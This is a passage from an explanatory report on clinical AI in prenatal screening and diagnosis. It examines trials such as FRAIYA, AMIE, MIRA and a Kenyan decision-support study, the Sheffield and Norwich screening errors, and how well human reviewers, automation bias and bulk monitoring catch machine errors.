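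European hospitals can now buy such software too. Hodson (2026) reported in *CE Mark Granted to BrightHeart's Prenatal AI Platform* that BrightHeart received the CE mark, which allows sales across the European Union, in June 2026. BrightHeart's *Product Regulatory Information* restricts its American view-recognition product to healthcare professionals.

Ultrasound AI (2026), which makes Delivery Date AI, describes it as an aid for pregnancies that are hard to date. In November 2026, UA.News' *Chile* reported a study that used the same company's model to detect signs of premature birth. Given one pregnancy that ended early and one that did not, the model correctly identified the early one 86% of the time. The American product is not meant for that purpose, but a doctor who sees an early predicted date may well infer a risk of premature birth anyway.

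### The FRAIYA trial

FRAIYA, a much larger trial also run by King's College London, should provide better evidence about detection. It began recruiting in April 2026 and has not reported any results. According to ISRCTN's *Fetal ultrasound randomised trial of AI-assisted workflow for anomaly detection* (2026), it aims to enrol 9,566 women at their routine anomaly scan by April 2027 and to finish at the end of June that year. It excludes women with a high-risk pregnancy or a known fetal anomaly, so its participants will be closer to an ordinary screening population than any group described above.

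Half the women will have a standard scan. The other half will have a scan with FraiyaScan, which helps the sonographer during the examination. According to the Health Research Authority's *Fraiya study version 1*, independent experts will then review those scans again with the help of FraiyaDetect's AI. This approach builds on the earlier trial. *Video Clip Extraction From Fetal Ultrasound Scans Using Artificial Intelligence* used that trial's recordings to test whether AI could pick out short clips of the heart for a specialist to check remotely.

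The study's main outcomes are the length of the scan and the share of congenital anomalies detected. The researchers will also count referrals to specialists, repeat scans and false positives, and will ask women and staff what they think of the system. They will check the scan results against diagnoses after birth, confirmation by a specialist, or both. This lets them include pregnancies that end in termination, but for some of those the specialist's opinion may be the only check.

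If the AI group does better, some or all of the improvement could come from the extra expert review that only this group receives, rather than from the AI. A third group, with expert review but no AI, would have separated the two effects. The distinction matters a good deal to anyone who hopes to remove the expert later, though it may not matter much to a hospital deciding whether to buy the whole package.

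Even 9,566 women may be too few to settle the question for heart defects. If 1% of the fetuses have one, each group will contain about 48 affected fetuses. If sonographers detect around half of those, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be roughly 20 percentage points either way, nearly as wide as in the trial of 78 women. The margin will be narrower for all anomalies combined, but the trial may include few or no babies with any given rare defect.

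## What human oversight can and cannot catch

In the FRAIYA trial, independent experts review every scan that a sonographer performs with AI. If the trial goes well, hospitals will want to know whether they still need those experts, which depends on the errors they can catch by reviewing scans.

Human oversight means a person's ability to notice, stop or reverse a system's decision, for one case or across many. It takes three main forms. With case-by-case approval, a person must agree to each output before anything happens to the patient. With live monitoring, the system acts while a person watches and can step in. With bulk review, a person checks many results together after they have taken effect, to see whether the totals look wrong.

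| Form | If the reviewer does nothing | Errors it suits | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case-by-case approval | The output has no effect | Outputs that conflict with something the reviewer knows about the patient | Wrong outputs that look ordinary |
| Live monitoring | The system carries on | Trouble that shows at once, such as a distressed patient | Harm that appears weeks later |
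| Bulk review | The results stand | Faults that push many results the same way | One-off mistakes |

People often describe all three as keeping a "human in the loop". Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, trace the idea to remotely controlled machines, where an operator receives information from sensors and sends commands back to the motors. The operator sees what each command did and can correct the next one. Wilson and colleagues argue that systems for making decisions about people usually lack this feedback. For example, the laboratory worker who authorises a lower-chance screening result will not be there when the baby is born to see whether the result was right.

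### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer improves on a machine's decisions only if they sometimes reach a better answer and can act on it. To do that, they need information the machine lacks, enough time, the skill to judge the case, and the power to overrule the machine.

The midwife who caught the wrongly copied neck measurement had information of this kind, because she found the correct figure, which the program had never received. The doctors in the Dublin case also had it, from two normal scans, but did not act on it. A reviewer who has only the machine's data can still help if the two make different mistakes. Suppose software misses 10 out of 100 heart defects, and a sonographer looking at the same images would miss 20. If their errors are independent, both will miss only two defects. If the sonographer misses everything the software misses, the review will catch none of the software's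 ten misses.

Human reviewers need time to check results, and that time is hard to find. Spending two minutes on each of the 97,446 lower-chance results in the earlier example would take about 3,250 hours, or roughly two years for one person. Reviewers also need skill, because they have to judge the cases the machine gets wrong without its help. A bystander using a defibrillator, for example, can't check its reading of the heart's rhythm, however much time there is.

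A reviewer may lack the power to overrule a system even when the reviewer is right. A nurse who suspects a fault in another hospital's software can only try to persuade its owners to look for it, which took four months in Sheffield in 2000.

### The Sheffield failure

The Sheffield fault was a date error in software that used no machine learning. *An Investigation into Error Detection and Recovery in UK National Health Service* (Chozos, 2009) reconstructed the events from the official inquiry's 2001 report.

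The immunology department at the Northern General Hospital used PathLAN, a program dating from 1988, to calculate the risk of Down's syndrome for pregnant women at nine hospitals. Like the combined test, PathLAN adjusted the risk for the woman's age at her expected delivery, but it used blood markers measured at about 15 to 17 weeks. Many programs of that period stored only the last two digits of a year. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) explains that they could go wrong when a calculation combined a date before 2000 with one after it. From January 2000, PathLAN calculated the women's ages incorrectly, and many of its risk estimates were too low.

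The program's errors were hard to notice because the numbers it produced were believable. If it had crashed or given every woman a risk of zero, someone would have noticed that day. *Down's test anguish for 154 women after error* (Herbert, 2000) describes a woman of 32 whose reported risk was 1 in 570. The correct figure was 1 in 150, but 1 in 570 does not look odd for a woman of that age. Chozos argues that errors of this sort are "almost impossible to detect in isolated cases".

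#### The warnings

A liaison sister (a senior nurse) at another hospital noticed by mid-January that she was getting fewer high-risk results than usual, and phoned the laboratory. She then saw a low-risk result for an older woman whose age alone should have put her in the high-risk group, and reported that too. A laboratory worker checked with the colleague who had tested PathLAN for date problems, and he assured her the program was fine. She therefore did not record the call in the book the laboratory kept by the phone for abnormal results. The sister began to keep her own tally. When she called again, someone told her there was no problem.

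In April, a midwife coordinator at a different hospital became worried that no high-risk results were arriving. She phoned on 2 May, but the man who answered did not think the matter serious enough to pass on. Later that week she reached the worker who had dealt with the liaison sister. The worker promised to tell a colleague, apparently did not, and did not connect the two hospitals' complaints. The laboratory had assured the sister that all was well, but it gave the coordinator no such assurance and just put her off.

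She persisted, and on 17 May she told the head of the department that she had received no high-risk result for five weeks. She also put her concerns in a letter. A senior colleague at the laboratory had already asked in April for an audit of the share of positive results, because the entries in the book looked wrong to him. The man responsible assumed that somebody had filled in the book badly, and did not do the audit. Now the head of department demanded it at once. The result reached his desk the next day as a note reading "1.7%", and he did not realise what it was. His wife was about to give birth, and he was away the day after.

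#### How the fault came to light

The laboratory found the fault through an unrelated request. Also on 17 May, antenatal staff asked for corrections to two women's dates of birth, one of which was wrong by a couple of years. The worker who had taken the earlier calls typed in the new dates, but the women's calculated risks did not change. The calculation started from age, so this had to be wrong. A colleague phoned one of the program's two authors, who was out, and left a voicemail.

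On 23 May the man who had asked for the audit finally read it. Only 2% of results had been positive since January, and the rate was low at every hospital that used the service. The program's author logged in the next morning and found and corrected the error within 37 minutes. The laboratory then spent about 12 hours searching its records for the women it had misinformed. The man who led the search learned of the liaison sister's calls only afterwards.

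According to Chozos, 158 women at high risk had received low-risk results. Two of them had late terminations and two gave birth to babies with Down's syndrome. Herbert, writing in the press a week after the repair, put the number of women at 154. The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening*, which covered the inquiry's findings in September 2001, reported 150 women, two terminations and four births. Chozos's figures are probably more reliable, because he worked through the inquiry report in detail. The newspaper may have counted all four affected pregnancies as births.

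Accounts of the discovery differ too. Thomas credits a health visitor in Yorkshire who noticed an unusual number of babies with Down's syndrome. Chozos's timeline doesn't mention this health visitor, and two or even four such births across nine hospitals would hardly have stood out.

The delay left the women with worse choices, because they were between 18 and 35 weeks pregnant when the hospital contacted them. The woman whose risk had changed from 1 in 570 to 1 in 150 told Herbert she did not know what to do, since an amniocentesis at that stage might make her lose a healthy baby.

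### Why the totals showed what single cases hid

A doctor who had to approve every PathLAN report would probably have approved nearly all the wrong ones, because they looked like the correct ones. The laboratory tested about 4,000 women while the fault lasted, and roughly 1 report in 25 was wrong. The liaison sister caught one of them because she knew the woman's age and how it should have affected the result.

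The number of positive results was much better evidence. If 5% of tests are normally positive (an illustrative figure, not one from Sheffield), the chance that any one test is not positive is 0.95, and the chance of n tests in a row without a positive is 0.95ⁿ.

| Tests in a row without a positive | Probability if nothing is wrong |
|---|---|
| 20 | 36% |
| 50 | 7.7% |
| 100 | 0.6% |
| 200 | 0.004% |

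A clinic with 20 negative results in a row has no reason to worry, but after 100 it should phone the laboratory, which should take the call seriously. This assumes that the women tested are much the same as before. Staff in Sheffield attributed the odd results to "a different mixture of women", The Independent reported. That could explain a small drop in positive results at one hospital, but not a long shortage of them at several.

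The midwife coordinator told the head of department that she normally expected five to ten high-risk results a week. That estimate seems too high, because the laboratory was testing only about 200 women a week for all nine hospitals. But even if she usually got one a week, the chance of getting none in five weeks would be less than 1%.

The laboratory was far better placed to notice the problem than either hospital because it had everyone's results. Its positive rate had dropped to about 2%, but would have been about 6% if the missed women had been included. In a typical four weeks, it should have found around 48 high-risk women but was finding about 16. A shortfall that large would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 such periods. Anyone who plotted the monthly total could have seen the problem in early February.

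*Software requirements for Down's syndrome (T21), Edwards' syndrome (T18) and Patau's syndrome* now requires English screening software to produce a monthly chart of the positive rate with its margin of error, separately for Down's syndrome and for the other two conditions. The software must also chart the blood and scan measurements over time, and log events such as a new batch of chemicals or a service of the analyser. Charts of the measurements would not have revealed the Sheffield fault, because the blood results were correct and the ages were wrong. Somebody also still has to read the charts, since having the data was not enough in Sheffield, where the head of the department had the crucial number on his desk.

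#### The Norwich error

In a later case, which again involved no AI, bulk review caught an error, though slowly. The Great Yarmouth Mercury reported that a staff member at the Norfolk and Norwich University Hospital had entered wrong information into the software for the combined test in July 2009. An outside quality assurance service that checked the hospital's figures every six months discovered the error. The hospital then reviewed 2,247 tests and found that 176 women had the wrong result.

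In Norwich, 164 low-risk women wrongly received high-risk results, and 119 of them went on to have a diagnostic test such as amniocentesis. Another 12 women who were at high risk received low-risk results. The newspaper quoted a miscarriage risk of 1 in 100 for the diagnostic procedures, so the 119 would be expected to cause about one miscarriage. The hospital said that none of the women had ended a pregnancy because of the wrong information. Bulk review found a fault that nobody had spotted in any single case, but too late for the women who had already received their results.

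### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that should lead one to reject it. The Sheffield laboratory had such evidence in January, when the liaison sister reported the older woman's result. The inquiry concluded, according to The Independent, that years of success had produced "a degree of overconfidence in the processes used and the software". Part of that confidence was in a colleague, though. The worker who took the call investigated, but stopped because the person who had tested the program told her it was sound.

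Experiments can measure automation bias, the tendency to defer to software, by showing doctors an AI's mistakes. In Morisset and colleagues' study, doctors followed Sonio Suspect in 70% of the cases in which it missed a finding. Automation bias may not explain all of these cases, because the same doctors missed 46% of findings without the AI, and the findings that the software missed were probably harder than average. The 70% should be compared with how often doctors miss those particular findings on their own.

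A doctor can also trust a false alarm too much. Jensen and Bjerring (2026), in *Between Theoretical and Empirical Ethics of Healthcare Artificial Intelligence*, note that in breast screening this could mean recalling healthy women for further tests. But they also cite evidence that physicians forgive human mistakes more readily than AI mistakes. A doctor who has seen the software fail once may start overruling it when it is right.

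#### When the team does worse than the machine

These two errors help explain a pattern in studies of doctors who work with AI. *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, an opinion article in the Hindustan Times by the physician Rajiva Gupta, describes an analysis of 52 such studies. Access to AI raised clinicians' performance by seven percentage points, but fewer than half of the human–AI teams did better than both the clinician and the AI working separately, and some did worse.

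Wilson and colleagues describe a similar result from a survey of more than a hundred studies in medicine and other fields. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. There were losses in tasks that involved making a decision and gains in tasks that involved creating something. Combining people and AI made the results worse when the AI was better than the people, and improved them when it was not.

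Suppose an AI gets 90 out of 100 cases right and a doctor gets 80. The doctor reviews the AI's answers and overrules 15 of them, correcting five errors but replacing ten right answers with wrong ones. The team gets 85, which a hospital will report as an improvement if it compares the team with the doctor alone, but as a loss if it compares the team with the AI alone.

More generally, let a be the share of cases the machine gets right, c the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and d the share of its right answers that the reviewer spoils. The review improves accuracy only if:

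c × (1 − a) > d × a

If the machine is right 90% of the time and the reviewing doctor corrects half its errors, review improves accuracy as long as the doctor wrongly overrules fewer than 5.6% of the right answers. If the machine is right 99% of the time and the doctor still corrects half its errors, the limit falls to about 0.5%. A doctor who wrongly overrules 2% of right answers would therefore improve accuracy with the weaker machine but reduce it with the stronger one.

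Machines are already more accurate than their reviewers at some tasks. Gupta cites a 2026 test on 311 cases with simulated health records, in which a system called MIRA made the right diagnosis 87.8% of the time and physicians 78.1%. An important limit of the formula is that it counts every error as equally bad. A reviewer who causes ten unnecessary specialist scans and catches one fatal heart defect lowers the accuracy figure but may well be worth employing. Patients also need more than accuracy. In a 2026 trial in Kenya that Gupta mentions, AI improved diagnoses but did not significantly reduce the number of treatments that failed.

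### Loss of skill

Reviewers build their skill by doing the work, and automation takes some of that work away. This can hurt their performance immediately. Wilson and colleagues cite 1990s research in which operators lost track of what was going on once a machine did the monitoring for them, and so performed poorly when they had to take over. Over time, people who rarely do a task may also get worse at it, or never learn it. Jensen and Bjerring report the concern that replacing radiologists with AI would deprive junior doctors of the cases they train on, even if the AI read the images just as well.

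The anomaly scan illustrates how this could happen. A sonographer who does 1,000 scans a year might see about ten fetuses with a heart defect. If software cleared 700 of those scans as normal, she would still see most of the abnormal hearts but far fewer normal ones, and she needs to know how much normal hearts vary to recognise an abnormal one. A trainee who started after the change might never see enough normal hearts. The tool in the King's College London trial takes the measurements itself, so sonographers who rely on it would also get less practice at measuring.

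The longer the software works well, the less practice staff have had at working without it, which weakens the usual reassurance that a person can always take over. A hospital could have its staff do some scans without the software, but it would then lose some of the time the software saves.

### Doctors reviewing Google's AMIE

Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a system based on a large language model that interviews patients and suggests diagnoses. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that is allowed to question patients but not to give them individual medical advice. A doctor must approve any diagnosis, or any recommendation about tests or treatment, before the patient receives it.

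The interview starts with a broad medical history. AMIE then asks questions to distinguish between possible diagnoses and gives the patient a summary to correct. A separate component checks each reply before the patient sees it and removes any medical advice. After the interview, the system writes a note in a standard medical format, covering what the patient reported, any measured findings, an assessment and a plan. It also drafts a message to the patient. The doctor sees the note, the draft and the full transcript, can edit the note and the draft, and then either approves the message or arranges to speak to the patient. The doctor can do this later, so nobody has to be present during the interview to supervise it.

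Vedadi and colleagues tested the arrangement in 60 simulated text consultations with actors as patients. They compared AMIE with early-career primary care doctors and with a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants. All three had to withhold advice in the same way, and experienced doctors reviewed all the cases. AMIE did better than both groups at taking histories, summarising cases and proposing diagnoses and plans, and the decisions after review were also better. Reviewing a case took doctors less time than a whole consultation had taken in earlier research.

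The comparison was somewhat unfair to the humans, because doctors do not normally interview a patient and then withhold their opinion. Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the study probably underestimates what clinicians can do. The nurse practitioners and physician assistants did better than the doctors on many measures, perhaps because they were more used to working this way.

Better final decisions do not show that the reviewing doctors caught AMIE's mistakes, since better drafts could have produced the same result. One note in Vedadi and colleagues' paper did not mention that the patient might need hospital care. An omission like that is hard to catch because nothing on the screen looks wrong. The transcript helps a doctor check whether the note matches the conversation, but it can't show what the patient would have said if AMIE had asked another question. To learn that, the doctor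 has to talk to the patient. Doctors reviewing Doctronic's prescription renewals in Utah lack the same kind of information.

#### A supervisor on the call

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 adults chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment at a Boston clinic. This version could tell patients about possible diagnoses, which it presented as matters to raise with their doctor. A physician watched every conversation live through a shared screen, out of the patient's sight. The physician had to step in if there was an immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or someone else, if the conversation caused serious distress or could lead to medical harm, or if the patient asked to stop.

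The supervising physicians never had to stop a conversation with any of the 100 patients, but the true rate of necessary interruptions could still be as high as about 3%, which would mean a great many in a national service. After each chat, the physician also talked to the patient and corrected any errors. This extra protection would be expensive to keep, because a doctor who watches a whole conversation and then discusses it with the patient saves no time. It makes sense for a first trial, and Brodeur and colleagues presented theirs as a test of feasibility.

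In 90% of cases, AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis recorded in the patient's chart eight weeks later. Assessors who did not know who wrote each plan rated AMIE's and the doctors' plans as similarly safe and appropriate, but found the doctors' more practical and better value for money. The study excluded patients with mental health complaints and, because of the hospital's research ethics rules, patients with a known pregnancy. It therefore gives no direct evidence about how such a system would handle a worried woman with a higher-chance screening result.

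### Breast screening with one human reader

In breast screening, two radiologists traditionally read each mammogram. Danish hospitals increasingly replace one of them with AI, but a person still looks at every image. Jensen and Bjerring explain that the AI acts as the first reader and that its assessment carries the same weight as a radiologist's, so the human second reader cannot overrule it alone.

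This AI is not autonomous by the definition used earlier, because a clinician reviews every case. Unlike most assistive systems, though, it has a vote equal to the doctor's. That equal vote conflicts with what Jensen and Bjerring call the Non-Autonomous AI Principle, the widely held view that AI in healthcare should never have a clinician's authority and that people should always be able to override it. Supporters of the principle argue that software makes errors it cannot reflect on, that doctors learn by checking and debating results, that patients want a human relationship, and that someone has to answer for mistakes.

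Jensen and Bjerring offer two explanations for why Danish practice allows what the principle forbids. The first is that there are too few radiologists for a very large number of standardised readings. The second is the emotional strain of cancer screening, diagnosis and treatment, which they think may make this use of AI acceptable when others are not.

The evidence on the Danish system comes from policy documents and press reports. It shows that Danish health authorities have adopted and promote the system, but it does not establish that radiologists and patients approve of it. Routine use is also weak evidence that a practice is sound. Sheffield's laboratory had used PathLAN routinely for 12 years, and according to the inquiry, that long success was part of the reason staff overlooked the warnings.

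A better argument for the Danish arrangement is that human readers fail too, sometimes for years. Chozos describes a consultant radiologist in Greater Manchester who misread 176 mammograms over two years. The radiologist cleared 28 women who turned out to have breast cancer, and the delay reduced 17 women's chances of survival. An AI reader with the same vote might have disagreed with the radiologist often enough for somebody to notice.

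A second reader would not have helped in another of Chozos's cases, because the mistake happened after the images were read and before the result letters went out. A west London screening service had no procedure to make sure that each woman received the right result. The error was discovered in October 2000, after one woman moved house and her new screening service looked at her old file. Investigators reviewed more than 174,000 screening episodes and found 123 women who had not received the right result. Eleven of them had a delayed diagnosis of breast cancer, and one woman's condition deteriorated and she died.

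In Denmark, the value of the remaining human reader depends partly on whether she forms her own opinion before seeing the AI's result. If she sees the result first, automation bias may lead her to agree with it, making her reading less of an independent check.

### Reviewers in name only

Wilson and colleagues use "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, to mean advertising a human reviewer to make a system look safe. They argue that the reviewer may have no measurable effect on the decisions, and that the public is then worse off than if nobody had mentioned one. People stop asking how well the system works, and an organisation can use flawed software while avoiding responsibility for the harm. Some legal protections apply only to decisions made entirely by machine, which gives organisations a further reason to add a nominal human reviewer.

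The paper is about language and concepts, reports no new measurements, and relies heavily on evidence from outside medicine. Even a hurried reviewer will catch an absurd output, such as a prescription for a hundred times the normal dose. The charge also applies to much ordinary medical practice, with or without AI. In the Nottingham case, the undated second signature raised the same suspicion about a human check, though the hospital trust disputed it.

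The override rate alone cannot show whether a doctor is checking the AI's outputs, because a doctor who has approved 1,000 of them without a change may have excellent software or may have stopped reading. A hospital could find out by inserting cases with known errors and counting how many the doctor catches, provided that none of those cases could reach a patient. It could also compare the time the doctor spends on each case with the time it takes to read one.

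If the doctor catches almost none of the planted errors, removing her takes little protection away from patients and makes it plain that the machine is deciding. In the Danish arrangement, at least, nobody pretends that the AI only advises. People can also keep some control without reviewing each case. Gupta cites UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in 2025 to give insulin-dose instructions to adults with type 2 diabetes. Clinicians set the targets and limits beforehand, and the system can withhold its advice or direct the patient to seek help.

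If nobody reviews each case, a hospital has to rely on reviewing results in bulk to discover a fault, which is slow when the condition is rare. A hospital that does 5,000 anomaly scans a year might have 50 heart defects among them and normally detect half. If it let software clear the normal scans, and a fault cut detection from 25 defects a year to 15, it would find about four of 12 defects in the first three months instead of six. Chance alone would produce a shortfall that large about one time in five. After a year the drop would be hard to explain by chance, but ten more babies would have been born with a heart defect that nobody was expecting, or fewer if some of the pregnancies had ended.

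Counting alarms would not reveal the fault much sooner. At a false positive rate of 3%, the software would raise about 150 false alarms a year, so the absence of ten correct ones would go unnoticed. In Sheffield, the laboratory could have seen the fault within a month because positive results were common, but a hospital screening for heart defects would have to wait for the births.

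## Whether greater accuracy gives a machine authority

Suppose a hospital waited for the births and found that its software had assessed fetal hearts more accurately than its sonographers had. Many people would confuse two kinds of authority and conclude that the software should decide.

A person or machine has epistemic authority if others should believe its judgements because it is more likely than they are to be right. Weather forecasters have this authority about tomorrow's rain. A person or machine has practical authority if it has a claim to be obeyed, so that others follow its directives instead of weighing the reasons themselves. When a surgeon tells an assistant to clamp an artery, the assistant does it without first working out whether he would have chosen to.

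Someone can have the authority of an expert without the authority to decide, or the reverse. A weather forecaster with a perfect record cannot order anyone to carry an umbrella. A football referee's decision can stand even when everyone in the stadium saw that it was wrong.

The combined test gives a woman a calculated chance, such as 1 in 700, which is a claim for her to believe. The cut-off applied to that chance works more like a directive, because it determines whether the NHS offers her the cell-free DNA test, regardless of how she would weigh the chance herself.

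### The argument from accuracy

The argument for letting the more accurate party decide runs as follows:

1. The system judges more accurately than clinicians.
2. More accurate judgement makes patients better off.
3. We should follow whoever makes patients better off.
4. So the system should decide.

*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care* (2026), an article in the medical journal JAMA by Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla, comes close to this argument. It rejects the common view that doctors who use AI will provide the best care. According to Medical Economics, it argues that people who correct an AI are likely to worsen its performance. Vinod Khosla is a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI. Owens (2026) reported in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* that five days after the article appeared, the American Medical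 Association published a framework in which it insisted that doctors remain central to care.

Some experiments support the JAMA article. The table gives results from three experiments that compared doctors, doctors with AI, and AI alone. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in Nature Medicine, collects these results.

| Task | Doctors | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
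| Diagnostic reasoning, 6 cases | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Choosing how to manage the patient, 5 cases | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Right diagnosis among ten suggestions, 302 cases | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |

The doctors improved with the AI's help in all three experiments but never matched its score, though they came within a point in the second. All the experiments used written cases that someone had already organized, and two used only five or six.

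### MIRA

MIRA, the system mentioned in the previous section, diagnosed 311 simulated cases more accurately than physicians did. Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues built it from OpenAI language models released in 2024 (*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, 2026), so newer models would probably do better.

MIRA works in a copy of a hospital record system that is not connected to real patients. It questions a simulated patient by text, requests examination findings, orders blood tests and scans, makes a diagnosis, prescribes drugs, schedules operations and admits the patient. The simulated patient is another language model, which answers only from a doctor's written history of a real patient at a Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019.

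| | MIRA | Four board-certified doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 87.8% | 78.1% |
| Asked for a physical examination | 97.1% | 87.8% |
| Share of the original blood tests requested | 51.1% | 28.3% |
| Share of the original procedures requested | 53.5% | 38.3% |

A second group, of six doctors with mixed experience, got 71.1% of the diagnoses right.

The correct answer in each case was the diagnosis that the Boston hospital recorded at discharge, so the doctors who treated the patients score 100% by definition. MIRA was better than ten other doctors at working out the treating doctors' conclusions from the notes. That is impressive, but it does not show that MIRA would have diagnosed the patients in person more accurately than the treating doctors did.

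The set-up probably also put the human doctors at a disadvantage. A doctor normally orders a standard panel of blood tests with one tick, but here everyone had to select each substance separately. This is tedious for a person but not for software, which may explain why the board-certified doctors requested so few tests.

*Towards Autonomous Medical Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), the journal's published referees' reports on an early draft, lists much of what the simulation leaves out. Every patient had one of eight known conditions, such as appendicitis or pneumonia, whereas real emergency patients often have several illnesses or none that can be identified. If MIRA or a doctor requested a test that the Boston team had not done, no result came back, so nobody could follow up a suspicion that the original doctors never had. One referee thought the simulated patient turned history-taking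 into extracting information from a text.

Another referee pointed out that every patient in the data had needed hospital admission. In response, Ferber and colleagues also tested MIRA on 80 constructed cases. It admitted all 38 patients who needed admission and nine of the 42 who could have gone home.

### Microsoft's diagnostic orchestrator

Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, runs several copies of a language model in different roles, which debate the possible diagnoses and whether each test is worth its cost. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) introduced the system and an evaluation in which a doctor or an AI starts with a short description of a case and has to request all other information. New results appeared in *Science* in October 2026.

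According to Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis*, the system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 difficult published cases, compared with 36% for doctors. On 325 emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) adds that the system's tests had a lower estimated cost.

The doctors' 36% came from cases that the New England Journal of Medicine chose because they are hard, so it does not mean that doctors misdiagnose most of their patients. A hospital would normally send such a patient to a specialist or a team, but the doctors in the comparison were general practitioners and internists working alone with reference materials, according to UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*. The debate between roles also contributed less than the headline suggests,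 since GPT-5 alone, with a short prompt, got 78.9% right.

The emergency cases have a different weakness, because their answers were marked against recorded diagnoses that were sometimes wrong. Clinicians checked the recorded diagnoses of 71 patients and corrected 13 of them (18%). If the unchecked records are wrong as often, some answers were wrongly marked correct or incorrect. The simulation could also generate a finding that was not in the record when someone asked for it.

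An earlier study in Science used real emergency records from a Boston hospital without filling in their gaps. In April 2026, KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026) reported that an OpenAI model had outperformed two experienced physicians who had the same information. According to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, the model's diagnosis at the first assessment on arrival was exact or very close in 67.1% of 76 cases, compared with 55.3% for the physicians, a difference of about nine patients. The model worked from text alone, and the researchers did not think the results justified replacing doctors.

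### From records to patients

A written record already contains the answers to a doctor's questions. Robert Wachter, a physician who writes about AI in medicine, has argued that patients usually do not know which facts matter, so someone has to draw those facts out. He cited an Oxford study in which AI did much worse when lay people described a case to it than when it had the written case. Emanuel and Baker-Butler replied, in Wachter's *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), that the lay people were describing somebody else's symptoms. A participant who read about the worst headache of a patient's life might tell the AI only about a bad headache, which a patient in that much pain would not do.

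In some studies, AI has outperformed doctors at parts of a consultation. Expert physicians judged Google's AMIE favourably on drawing out the main complaint in 97% of consultations, compared with 50% for doctors, although the patients were actors and the doctors had to use an unfamiliar text chat. In a study of 461 real visits, an AI first questioned the patients and recommended treatment. Doctors then saw the same patients with access to the AI's recommendations, which they may not have read, and their own recommendations were still worse.

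On this evidence, AI is probably already more accurate than clinicians at naming a likely diagnosis from a good written record, and it may well become more accurate at interviewing patients. That does not make it more accurate at every medical task, and the studies of fetal scans mostly tested software as an aid to the person reading them. A model that scores well can also give dangerous advice. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* describes an evaluation of 31 language models in which recommendations could have caused severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases, and a model's score on medical knowledge predicted its safety only moderately well.

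### The Kenyan trial

Better judgement helps patients only if it changes what happens to them. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a test of this in 16 clinics in and around Nairobi between April and July 2025. The clinics rely on clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and see patients on their own. The researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to work with an AI tool and 51 without it, and the officers saw 9,691 patients.

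The tool, AI Consult, used OpenAI's GPT-4o. It processed the officer's notes during the visit and displayed advice automatically, including a red alert for anything it flagged as wrong or harmful. The officer could ignore the advice. An earlier study in the same clinics, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), had found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool.

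Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the trial's visits also preferred the work done with AI. The odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with AI as without it, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. But treatment failure within 14 days, the trial's main outcome, occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group.

After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with AI as without it (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the result because patients seen with and without AI were spread unevenly across clinics and officers. At one clinic, 585 patients saw an officer without AI and 90 saw one with it. The best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with AI, but the data are compatible with anything from 13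 fewer to one more.

The AI may still have been useful. Only about 20 patients in 1,000 had a treatment failure without it, so preventing five of those failures would be worthwhile, and the tool cost about four US cents per patient. Agweyu and colleagues also note that these clinics already audited their care, which left less to improve, and that detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

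A large improvement in diagnosis can lead to a much smaller improvement in patients' outcomes. As a hypothetical example, suppose AI spots 100 wrong diagnoses among 1,000 patients, and the officers accept 60 of the corrections. In 30 of those 60 cases, the treatment is the same under either diagnosis. Of the other 30 patients, 25 would have recovered within two weeks anyway, so the AI has prevented five failures.

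Emanuel and his co-authors could reply that the fault lay with the officers. Experts judged 92% of the advice behind 1,000 red alerts to be safe and appropriate, or mostly so, yet the officers followed it fully in only 19.5% of those cases and rejected it in 23.2%. The experts thought the officers' choice was justified in 28.4% of cases. Perhaps an AI that decided for itself would have done better, but the trial cannot show whether it would, and 4.2% of the advice was unsafe or inappropriate to some degree.

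The AI also depended on what the officers observed. Michigan Public (2026) describes a more recent visit in which a clinical officer named Njeri listened to an infant's heart, heard a whoosh and referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri says the check would not have happened without the AI's prompt, but the AI could not have heard the murmur. A two-week measure might also miss the benefit to such a child, since many heart defects take longer to cause obvious harm.

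Sumant Ranji, a physician who replied to the JAMA article, urges caution for a related reason. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, he draws on medicine's long experience of trying to improve quality, which researchers traditionally assess by structure, process and outcome. A correct diagnosis is part of the process, and how much it improves the outcome depends on which treatments exist, whether the patient can get them, and what the patient wants from them.

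### Raz's two conditions

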